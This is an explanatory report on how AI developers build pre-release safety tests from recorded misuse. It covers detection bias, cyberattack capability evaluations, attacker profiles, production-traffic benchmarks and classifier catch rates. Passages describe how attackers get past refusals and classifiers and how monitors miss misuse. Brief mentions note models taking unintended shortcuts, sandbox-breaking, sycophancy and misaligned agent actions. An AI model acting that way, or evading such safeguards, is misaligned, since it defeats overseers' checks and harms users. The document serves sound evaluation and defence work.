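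Public incident databases bring such reports together. Goldstein and Sastry use healthcare and aviation databases as models because they include near misses and harmless events as well as accidents. A refused request for help with an attack would be a kind of near miss, so a similar database of AI misuse could include attempts that never make the news. They recommend classifying every entry the same way, paying staff to keep the database complete, and letting people report anonymously to a trusted third party if reporting is voluntary. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot may report a mistake to help others avoid it, but a fraudster has no reason to report a fraud. Entries therefore have to come from victims, companies or the press, and a database that relies on the press will contain the cases journalists found interesting.

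### How missing cases distort a set of tests

Suppose investigators find 60 cases of misuse A and 20 of misuse B. Each case of A has a 0.6 chance of getting through every filter and into the record, but each case of B has only a 0.05 chance.

| | Misuse A | Misuse B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 60 | 20 |
| Chance of detection | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Estimated true total | 100 | 400 |
| Share of recorded cases | 75% | 25% |
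| Share of all misuse | 20% | 80% |

A developer who divides its test tasks in proportion to recorded cases will give A three quarters of them, although B is four times as common. The correction is to divide each count by its chance of detection:

estimated total = cases found ÷ chance of detection

Smaller differences at each filter can produce the large gap between 0.6 and 0.05. If a case of A has a 90% chance of passing each of five filters, its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.6. If a case of B has a 55% chance at each filter, its chance of passing all five is 0.55⁵, or about 0.05.

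Finding more cases doesn't necessarily make the record more representative. Goldstein and Sastry make this point using research on cyberattack data, where the cases that stay private may differ from the public ones. In the example, if investigators got better at finding A but not B, and raised A's chance of detection to 0.8, they would have 80 cases of A and still 20 of B. The record would be more complete, but A's share of it would rise from 75% to 80%.

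The correction is easy to calculate but hard to use, because the chance of detection is the number of cases found divided by the true total, which is what the investigators are trying to learn. Errors in that chance also matter most for the misuse that is hardest to detect. If the real chance for B were 0.025 instead of 0.05, the true total would be 800 instead of 400. Even if 0.05 is exactly right, random variation in the number of cases found will typically move the estimate for B by about 90 in either direction, compared with about 8 for A. If the chance is zero, as it is for a company trying to observe people who only use local models, the company will find no cases and the correction can't produce an estimate.

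### Ways to estimate what is missing

Testers can estimate the chance of detection by committing harmless imitation misuse and counting how much of it the company catches. If outside testers ran 100 imitation operations and the company noticed five, the estimate would be 0.05. In 2024 Goldstein and Sastry wrote that no third party was yet verifying that AI companies would catch particular misuses. The method is limited because testers will tend to copy operations that somebody has already caught.

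A random audit avoids that problem. Reviewers read a random sample of the traffic that the company's systems didn't flag, and use what they find to estimate how much misuse the systems miss. But serious misuse is probably rare. If it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, reviewers who read 10,000 will most likely find none. They could then conclude only, with 95% confidence, that misuse makes up less than about three conversations in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean as many as about 30,000 harmful ones. Reading more conversations costs more money and intrudes on more innocent users. Reviewers would also miss cases like the dating apps unless they sampled whole accounts instead of single conversations.

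Companies can use reviewers' time better by concentrating on riskier users. Anthropic did something like this when it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm as well as good. The search gives a better idea of what those institutions do with Claude than a handful of striking cases would. But because Anthropic chose the users in advance, the results can't be used to estimate misuse by anyone else.

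Sharing records between companies helps them find actors who use several companies' models, but misuse that none of the companies saw still goes unrecorded. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other developers whose models the studio had used, and OpenAI's tip about Kenya let Anthropic find accounts it might have missed.

Two partial records can, however, give an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count wild animals. Suppose that one way of detecting misuse finds 50 cases, another finds 40, and 10 cases appear in both lists. The second method found 10 of the first method's 50 cases, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all cases, its 40 cases imply a total of 200:

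estimated total = (cases found by the first method × cases found by the second) ÷ cases found by both

This works only if being caught by one method doesn't change the chance of being caught by the other. With AI misuse it probably does, because an actor careless enough to be caught by one system is likely to be caught by the other. If carelessness raised the overlap from 10 cases to 20, the estimate would fall from 200 to 100, and the investigators would wrongly conclude that they had found most of the misuse. Tips between companies also increase the overlap. The Kenyan operator appears in both companies' records because one told the other, so that match isn't evidence of how well either finds such people unaided. To use this method, companies would have to compare their lists before they started sharing tips.

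A rough estimate may still be enough to decide what to test. If the investigators in the earlier example knew only that B's chance of detection was between 0.02 and 0.1, B's true total could be anything from 200 to 1,000. B would then make up between 67% and 91% of all misuse. The developer wouldn't know the exact share, but it would know that giving B a quarter of the tasks was too little.

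## Turning incident records into attack scenarios

A developer that knows roughly which kinds of misuse are common must still turn thousands of records into a few dozen tests. Google DeepMind has published the most fully documented method for doing this, which covers cyberattacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) starts with Google Threat Intelligence Group's records of more than 12,000 attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. It ends with 50 test tasks and a trial on one model.

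The method has four stages. Testers assemble a set of typical attacks, work out which steps take the most resources, test a model on those steps, and estimate how far it would reduce the resources needed. Rodriguez and colleagues focus on resources because the amount required has kept some attacks out of most people's reach. Finding a zero-day flaw, for example, can take specialists months, so a model that did much of the work would let far more people try. An ordinary test score can show that a model is good at reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but not which attacks will become easier or what a defender should protect first.

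### Choosing typical attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues adapted the way economists measure inflation, which is to track the price of a basket of goods that represents what people buy. Their basket contains typical attack chains, and testers track what each would cost an attacker as models improve. The researchers plan to keep updating the basket, which can include attacks they expect as well as those already common.

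To fill it, they looked for variety in attackers' methods, targets and motives. They then ranked the attacks by likely impact, concentrating on scenarios that would do great damage, and by likelihood. To judge likelihood, they relied on Google Threat Intelligence Group's analysis of how known "advanced persistent threat" groups use AI. These are skilled, well-funded hacking groups that usually work for a state.

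They settled on seven types of attack for their tests:

| Type | What the attacker does | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into giving up access | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
| Malware | Runs harmful software on the victim's machines | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Floods a service with traffic until it fails | Attack on Dyn, 2016 |
| Man in the middle | Intercepts traffic between two parties | Superfish, 2015 |
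| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input | TalkTalk data breach, 2015 |
| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants harmful code in a web page that others visit | Roundcube webmail attacks, 2024 |

Recorded misuse had its clearest influence at this stage, because what the hacking groups did with AI helped decide which attacks the testers would study. The selection effect in those records also affects this choice, since criminals such as the ShinyHunters affiliates and groups that Google has never identified may have different habits from state-backed groups. Security specialists knew all seven types long before anyone used a language model in an attack, so the records probably helped more with ranking familiar attacks than with finding new ones.

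### Finding the most expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues divided each attack into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For each stage, they considered how much time, labour and knowledge it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.

A simplified chain shows why the stages need separate estimates. Suppose an attack has four stages that take 10, 5, 200 and 20 hours, or 235 hours in total. The saving from a model's help is:

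share of cost saved = hours saved ÷ total hours

A model that halves the time needed for the first stage saves the attacker 5 hours, or 2% of the total, while halving the third stage saves 100 hours, or 43%. A model that is equally good at both tasks could therefore save about twenty times as much time on one as on the other.

Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of an attack's estimated cost. In the example, only the 200-hour stage qualifies. If a model cuts that stage to 20 hours, the whole attack takes 55 hours. The first stage still takes 10 hours, but its share of the total rises from 4% to 18%, and the last stage's share rises from 9% to 36%. Both are now bottlenecks, so testers have to repeat the analysis as models improve, or they will keep testing for savings that attackers have already made.

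One of the two sources for the estimates was a set of incident timelines from Mandiant, which break real attacks down phase by phase. Mandiant draws on its work for victims, its monitoring of clients' networks and its study of attackers. The researchers used the timelines to draw up an initial list of what makes each type of attack hard.

The other source was expert judgement. Ten Google specialists who attack systems to test them estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Each expert estimated two attacks, giving a range for the days of work and direct expenses at every stage. To make the answers comparable, they all assumed the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI. Seven of the attacks were each estimated by two experts, who then reviewed each other's reasoning.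 One expert estimated each of the other six, and a second commented on the result. The researchers converted days of work into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malware or another means of attack | 9 | 35.9% |
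| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does the intended damage | 5 | 17.6% |

These figures are partly subjective, and a single case can change them a lot. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds. Rough estimates are good enough when one stage accounts for most of the total. In the simplified chain, if the 200-hour stage actually took 100 hours, halving it would still save 37% of the total. Errors matter more when costs are spread evenly across stages, as they were for the major data breaches in the survey.

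The survey also recorded only days and money. It held knowledge constant by using one hypothetical attacker, and it priced each attack once, so it didn't measure how much a model lowers the cost of attacking a hundred targets instead of one. That is a serious omission, because Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale.

The researchers chose the 13 attacks for their severity, not from the 12,000 recorded uses of AI, and the most recent is from 2023. Using these attacks as a baseline makes sense because testers need to know what an attack costs without AI before they can work out how much AI reduces that cost. But it means that observed misuse of AI shaped the choice of attack types much more than it shaped the costs.

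### Testing a model on the bottlenecks

For the tests, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Each challenge required at least one bottleneck skill. Some involved finding and exploiting a flaw in a single machine, and others involved avoiding detection or reaching a goal across a simulated network. The model received an attacker's goal, a description of the setting and instructions for its tools, and could run up to 30 commands, one at a time. The challenges were unpublished, so a model could not have learned the answers in training.

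The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both of the simplest ones, which check only that a model can follow instructions, as well as 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 12, with six easy challenges and no hard ones.) Over repeated attempts, it succeeded 209 times out of 1,270, or 16%.

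| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.1% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

Many of the failures were mundane errors, such as getting the syntax of a command wrong or inventing an option, and one could ruin a long sequence of steps. The model also fell back on generic strategies or tried small variations of something that wasn't working. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a serious one.

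They also concluded that earlier tests had neglected evasion, where the model did best. But they connect evasion mainly with installation and with command and control, which had the two lowest cost estimates in the survey, so by the framework's measure a model that helps with these stages saves an attacker little. Evasion may still deserve the attention, because an attacker who gets caught early gains nothing, however cheap the attack was. Evasion was also the most common kind of help in Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts.

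The link between records and tests is weakest in the challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues selected them from an existing library owned by Pattern Labs, a security testing company. They looked for challenges that matched the bottlenecks instead of writing new ones from recorded cases. A challenge chosen this way can test a skill that attackers need without resembling anything an attacker has done, and a bottleneck with no good match in the library may go untested. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company developed the 50 challenges with a third party, so its staff may have influenced them more than the word "library" implies.

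Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, works for other developers too. Its *From Scripts to Strategy* covers 48 challenges that the company ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If several developers depend on the same supplier, a kind of attack missing from its library could go untested at all of them.

### From scores to costs

Rodriguez and colleagues present the final stage's results as a heatmap, a grid of attack types and attack stages that shows where a model might make attacks cheaper. They don't quantify any of the cost reductions, even though cost was the reason for building the framework.

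These tests give little basis for estimating how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs. A 30% success rate in malware development does not make malware 30% cheaper to develop. The saving could be much larger if attackers can see at once that an attempt has failed and easily try again, but there might be no saving if every attempt needs hours of checking. To measure the saving directly, testers would have to time people doing the same work with and without the model, which is slow and expensive. The heatmap is best used as a guide to where such an experiment would be worth running.

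### Harder tests for later models

Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores are now out of date. According to Google, by November 2025 its Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly.

Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved only one hard challenge, but the test conditions had also changed. Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and run Python scripts, and the testing software prompted it to reconsider its plans. Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

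Google had expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it worked with the same third party on a harder set of 13. Each one simulates a full attack, in which a model might have to study a network, break in, explore further and then break into a second machine. Unlike the first set, the new one covers all seven types of attack in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13.

Based on that result, Google decided that the model had not reached its "critical capability level" for cyberattacks, the point at which a model helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. The model had passed the alert threshold, a lower level that Google uses to identify models that may soon reach the critical one.

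The harder tests resemble what GTG-1002 did with Claude Code, but there is no sign that the case led to them. Google's stated reason for them is that models were becoming more capable. Google already had preliminary results in the month Anthropic disclosed the operation, so the disclosure is unlikely to have prompted the work.

*Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 88.2% in October 2026 on SEC-bench Pro, a separate test of work with software vulnerabilities. That score can't be compared with the results on Google's own challenges, but a model's failure to carry out whole attacks in 2025 is poor evidence about what its successors can do.

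Even at the time, a model that scored 0 out of 13 could still have helped an attacker do a good deal of harm. In the simplified 235-hour attack, a model that could do everything except the 5-hour stage would fail an end-to-end test every time. A person who did that stage by hand would still save 230 hours, or 98% of the work. Some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures were syntax errors that a competent hacker could correct in seconds. Real attackers also do part of the work themselves, as they did in most of Anthropic's September 2026 cases.

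Tests of separate skills can also overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of seven stages will complete all seven unaided only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷) if it gets one attempt at each. To measure how much a model helps a human attacker, a developer needs to test the two together and decide what kind of attacker to include.

### Choosing an attacker to simulate

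The same help can save a professional a few hours and make the whole attack possible for a beginner. Rodriguez and colleagues imagined a Google expert throughout, which let them compare attacks, but their estimates provide little information about beginners. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources they assume an attacker has, for attackers ranging from novices to advanced persistent threat groups.

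Many developers don't clearly describe the attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a start-up, was unusually specific about one cyber threat, describing the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker.

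Zhang argues that a test result is hard to interpret unless the test's designers say what kind of attacker they had in mind. Two developers may both report that a model gives attackers little uplift, when one was thinking of beginners and the other of professionals. Their results look comparable but use different baselines. Zhang therefore proposes describing every simulated attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

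| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | A choice it could affect in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Achieves things that experts thought impossible | Whether testers may modify the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Who plays the attacker |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Whether testers divide up the work |
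| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Which tools and machines are available |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How many attempts to pay for |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | How long the test runs |

The number of attempts shows how much these assumptions can matter. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 23% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵), and one who makes 100 has a chance of over 99%. Zhang asks which of these two cases better reflects the time and money a given attacker has, which a developer can't answer without having described the attacker.

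Zhang wrote the proposal mainly for developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can tighten the safeguards later if it described the likely attacker wrongly. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, so the description has to be right before release. Yet Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published such descriptions.

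One objection is that companies worry about different threats and shouldn't have to share a single list of attackers. Zhang replies that companies can describe attackers in the same terms without agreeing on whom to fear, which would at least let outsiders see where they disagree. The number of possible profiles is a harder practical problem. Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four allow 12,500 profiles (5⁵ × 4), too many for any developer to test.

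Recorded misuse can narrow the choice of attacker attributes. The scaffolding that GTG-1002 built around Claude would put the group in at least Zhang's third tier for technical sophistication, "advanced". Its suspected state backing suggests a sizeable organisation. Its financial resources are harder to estimate, because an AI company sees an attacker's prompts but not their finances. A tester could fix the attributes that the evidence supports and run the scenario with several values for the rest.

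Unlike the MITRE catalogue, Zhang's profiles can also describe people who haven't attacked anyone yet. Separating the attributes makes unusual combinations easier to notice, such as a small group with little money but plenty of expertise and patience. Six attributes should also work better than skill alone, because skill was only weakly related to risk in Guru and colleagues' study.

The tiers will need revising, though, because AI changes what people in each tier can do. Zhang puts people who build automated workflows around a model two tiers above those who only write prompts. Now that anyone can download software like GTG-1002's, someone in the lowest tier can start with a tool that until recently only an advanced group could make. A developer that assumed in its tests that a "basic" attacker only types into a chat window would underestimate what that person could do.

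## Building tests from recorded user traffic

A developer can also build tests directly from what people type into its public models, without a case study. Staff or software pick out conversations, remove personal data and label each one as acceptable or harmful. Testers then give the same messages, or rewritten versions of them, to the next model. This method can supply thousands of examples, including everyday misuse too routine for a threat report. But a single conversation may reveal little about the operation behind it, and every step of preparing it can distort the test.

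### Choosing the conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results on a test set called Production Benchmarks ("production" is the software industry's word for a live service), which OpenAI had introduced shortly before with ChatGPT agent. Recent models had reached near-perfect scores on its older test, which consisted of requests for forbidden content, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. The replacement uses conversations that resemble those on the live service, and most have several rounds of messages and replies. A language model grades the replies against OpenAI's policies.

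OpenAI has since changed how it describes the set. It called the conversations "representative of production data" for GPT-5, then representative of "challenging examples from production data" for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, explains that the examples are challenging because the company built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. By then it also had sets based on live traffic for agents' actions and for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, keep the section heading "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, so the set may have changed again.

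The production benchmarks are a documented link between observed use and pre-release tests, which most threat reports don't provide. However, OpenAI sorts the results by type of forbidden content, not by threat actor, and doesn't connect the benchmark conversations to any operation in its threat reports. It also doesn't say whether the conversations contain users' own words or rewritten versions.

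Choosing conversations that earlier models handled badly keeps a test hard, but it favours the new model. Suppose two equally safe models each mishandle 2% of conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. If testers collect 100 conversations that the old model got wrong, the new one will mishandle only about two of them and look far safer than it is. Related models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in another test of GPT-6 Astra. The test uses jailbreaks that attacker models developed against earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says those earlier models' lower scores are to be expected.

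### Removing personal data

Conversations about misuse often contain personal data about victims as well as users. A scammer may paste in a victim's messages, or a hacker may paste in a list of stolen passwords. Deleting names may not be enough, because a job title, a town and a date can together identify someone.

Deleting too much from a recorded conversation can spoil the test. If a user asks for a message that will persuade a named defence official to open a file, the official's job helps make the request suspicious. Replacing the job with a blank makes the request look more innocent, and might also lead a model to recognise the conversation as a test. Testers can substitute an invented official in an invented ministry, but they have to know which details matter.

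Analysts can also study traffic without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described one system for this, Clio, in a 2024 paper. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted to do. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out identifying details. The system discards groups that contain too few people, and analysts browse the rest. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

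Testers could use summaries like these to learn what people ask for and how often, then write new prompts of the same kind, so that no user's words would enter the test. But the new prompts would lack the odd phrasing and false pretexts that real misusers try, and discarding small groups could leave out rare but serious misuse.

The law also restricts reuse. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than it needs to. The regulation doesn't cover data that nobody can trace back to a person, but it does cover data in which names have been replaced with codes if someone can reverse the replacement. A developer could argue that safety testing is compatible with running a secure service. That argument is easier to make for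 a small set of conversations with identifying details carefully removed than for an archive of raw ones.

Developers' promises to customers can also limit how they test with recorded traffic. Contrast Security, a software security company, reports that Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, logs staff access to it and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. Testers using this traffic would have to select it and remove personal details within weeks, perhaps before they knew what the next model's tests would need. Anthropic has also said it will not train models on this data. That commitment doesn't in itself rule out testing, but developers often train a model to fix problems that tests reveal, so a conversation used only for testing can still influence training indirectly.

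### Labelling the conversations

Anthropic used recorded traffic to test whether its classifiers block the right requests to find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit and defenders repair. It reported results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Fable 5.1 in September. Staff sampled conversations that the company's monitoring probes had identified as being about finding vulnerabilities. A language model then graded the sample, using an aggregation method that Anthropic says protects users' privacy.

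The test separates searches of source code, which programmers write, from searches of compiled binaries, which computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the binary, so Anthropic wants its classifiers to allow source-code searches and block binary searches. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer source-code searches than Fable 5 did. Claude Sonnet 5, included for comparison, failed to block some binary searches.

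For a second test, Anthropic sampled a broader mix of cybersecurity conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a model to label which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive conversations than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Developers need this sort of test because a classifier could catch all misuse by blocking everything.

The correct label is often hard to determine. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories:

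| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a known vulnerability | Allow |

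Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ mainly in who does it and with whose permission. A recorded conversation may contain no evidence of either, or may include a false claim of permission. Removing personal data can make the work even harder to judge by deleting a company name that a grader could have checked.

Some labels also go out of date. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. When competitors catch up, the same search becomes less dangerous, and its label may need to change. Policy changes can also make labels wrong. From Opus 5 onwards, Anthropic allowed everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities, so blocking such a search became a mistake, though it had often been intended before. Testers have to review the labels each time they reuse old conversations.

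Both human and machine graders make mistakes. For GPT-5, OpenAI checked a grader that looked for factual errors and found that people agreed with it 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. Labelling mistakes matter most when scores are high. If five of 100 conversations labelled as misuse are legitimate, a classifier that blocks 99 of the 100 blocks at least four legitimate ones.

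### When a detector supplies its own test

Suppose that a monitor flags 80% of the misuse of a public model. Testers take a sample of the flagged conversations, and a new classifier catches 99% of them. Out of every 1,000 cases of misuse, the monitor flagged 800, and the new classifier would catch about 792 of those. Nobody has tested it on the other 200. It might miss all of them or catch all of them:

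lowest possible catch rate = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0 = 79.2%

highest possible catch rate = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 1 = 99.2%

A developer that reported 99% would therefore be reporting almost the best case. Sampling more of the flagged conversations would make the 99% more precise but would not narrow the range. The developer also rarely knows what share of misuse its monitor flags. If the monitor flags half rather than 80%, the true catch rate could be as low as 49.5%.

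If the new classifier learned from conversations that the old monitor flagged, it will tend to miss what that monitor missed, so the true rate is likely to be nearer the bottom of the range. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers on "violative cyber exchanges" and on attacks from automated red-teamers. The automated attacks could help because no monitor had to find them first.

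Fable 5's safeguards also work in two stages. The first screens the model's internal activity, and a second classifier makes the final decision on whatever the first flags. If the monitor in the example were the first stage of such a system, the 200 cases it missed would never reach the second. The system's catch rate would then be exactly 79.2%, however well the second stage did in its own test.

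Anthropic's vulnerability-finding set is open to the same problem because Anthropic used its own probes to select the conversations. Its description of the set omits the number of conversations and the share of relevant traffic the probes catch, so readers can't work out the range. The problem matters more for conclusions about how many malicious searches get through than for the main improvement Anthropic reports, which is that Fable 5.1 blocks less legitimate work than Fable 5 did.

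Flagged conversations are still useful for checking that a new classifier catches what the old one caught. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Both could be true if the requests it stopped blocking were legitimate. Testers could check this by replaying misuse that the previous classifier blocked. This would reveal any that the new classifier lets through, but not misuse that both classifiers miss.

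To narrow the range, testers need cases that the monitor didn't find, perhaps from outside tips, investigations or audits of unflagged traffic. They may not need many. Suppose they find 50 such cases and the new classifier catches 30, or 60%. The estimate becomes:

estimated catch rate = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 91.2%

Allowing for chance in a sample of 50, the rate would probably be between about 88% and 94%, a much narrower range than before. This assumes that the 50 cases are typical of everything the monitor missed, but they may not be, because cases that come from tips have their own biases.

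### Replaying a conversation

A recorded conversation contains the old model's replies as well as the user's messages. Testers can keep those replies and ask the new model to answer only the last message. This preserves the context, but the new model then continues a conversation in which the old model may already have agreed to help. Alternatively, testers can send the user's messages one at a time and let the new model answer each, but later messages may then stop making sense. For example, a user who wrote "now make the second version more urgent" was responding to text from the old model that the new model may have refused to write.

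The old model's behaviour also affects how much there is to replay. If it refused at once, the user may have given up or moved to another service after a single blunt request, whereas if it complied, the record may cover a whole project. The record is therefore most informative about what users attempted in areas where the old safeguards were weak. It can also understate what people will ask of a stronger model, because users adjust their requests to what they think a model can do.

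Recorded agent sessions are even harder to replay because each command gets a response from a computer. If the new model issues a different command, the recording contains no response to it, and testers have to simulate one. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test looked for misconduct by the model rather than its users, but it shows that a developer can use recorded agent work on a large scale.

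A fixed conversation can predict real behaviour well when users have no reason to change what they do. OpenAI tested GPT-5's main model and GPT-4o for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The new model scored 64% lower on a fixed set of messages. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The measures differ, but the reductions were similar in size.

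Misuse is less likely to show such close agreement. Someone who receives less flattery will probably carry on as before, but a fraudster who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, invent a reason for it or split it into harmless-looking parts. A replayed test ends at the refusal and counts it as a success, so developers also use automated attackers that react to each answer.

### Comparing scores between releases

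Revising these tests makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means a safer model. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those in the GPT-6 Astra card, because the conversations, policies and graders may all have changed. The older models can also change. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared the new model with the latest versions of its live models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch.

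Comparing the results in Anthropic's two cards can be misleading because the test changed between them. Both cards report how often models responded harmlessly to single harmful requests on claude.ai, the company's consumer service. Anthropic doesn't say that these requests came from user traffic, but any test that changes has the same problem.

| Model | Score in July 2026 card | Score in September 2026 card |
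|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.51% | 99.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.54% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 99.53% |

The September card shows practically no difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 in the rate of harmful responses. Comparing Fable 5.1's score of 0.47% with Fable 5's July score of 1.49% would instead suggest a drop of about two thirds. Anthropic attributes changes in older models' scores to routine updates to its evaluations. But the scores for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 stayed the same, so a change specific to Fable 5, such as new instructions on claude.ai, may explain its changed score better than new test questions.

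The most direct remedy is to run older models on the new test. After Anthropic replaced some tasks in its test of resistance to automated cyberattackers, it reran three earlier models alongside Fable 5.1. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. A developer could also keep some conversations unchanged from one release to the next, as long as it never trains on them or on near-copies, since one spammer may send almost the same message from hundreds of accounts.

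Outside researchers can rerun a public benchmark on any model they can access, but not a test built from users' private conversations. The privacy rules that protect those users make it difficult for a developer to publish the conversations. Anyone who wants to know whether one model handles recorded misuse better than another therefore has to rely on the comparisons the developer chose to run.

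## Tests for malicious cyber use

Hacking offers the most material for comparing recorded misuse with pre-release tests. Anthropic has published a great deal about both, so its system cards are a good place to see how well the tests match the misuse.

### Requests to a coding agent

The simplest is the Claude Code test, in which Anthropic runs 61 forbidden requests and 61 permitted ones ten times each. Besides malware, the forbidden requests ask for code for flooding a website with traffic and software for monitoring someone without their consent. The permitted ones include mapping a network and checking a website for vulnerabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic reported these results for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, and for three earlier models:

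| Model | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

With only 61 requests in each half, small differences mean little. The gap between 90.3% and 90.7% amounts to two runs out of 610.

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs, but the average doesn't show how those failures were distributed. If they all came from the same six requests, Anthropic would know what to fix, and someone making any of the other 55 requests would be refused every time. If they were spread evenly, an attacker could repeat any request until it worked, since a 9.7% chance of success per try gives about a 64% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

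Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers that protect its public services, so the scores show how the model behaves on its own. On most interfaces, when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Many of the 59 failures might therefore never have reached a real user.

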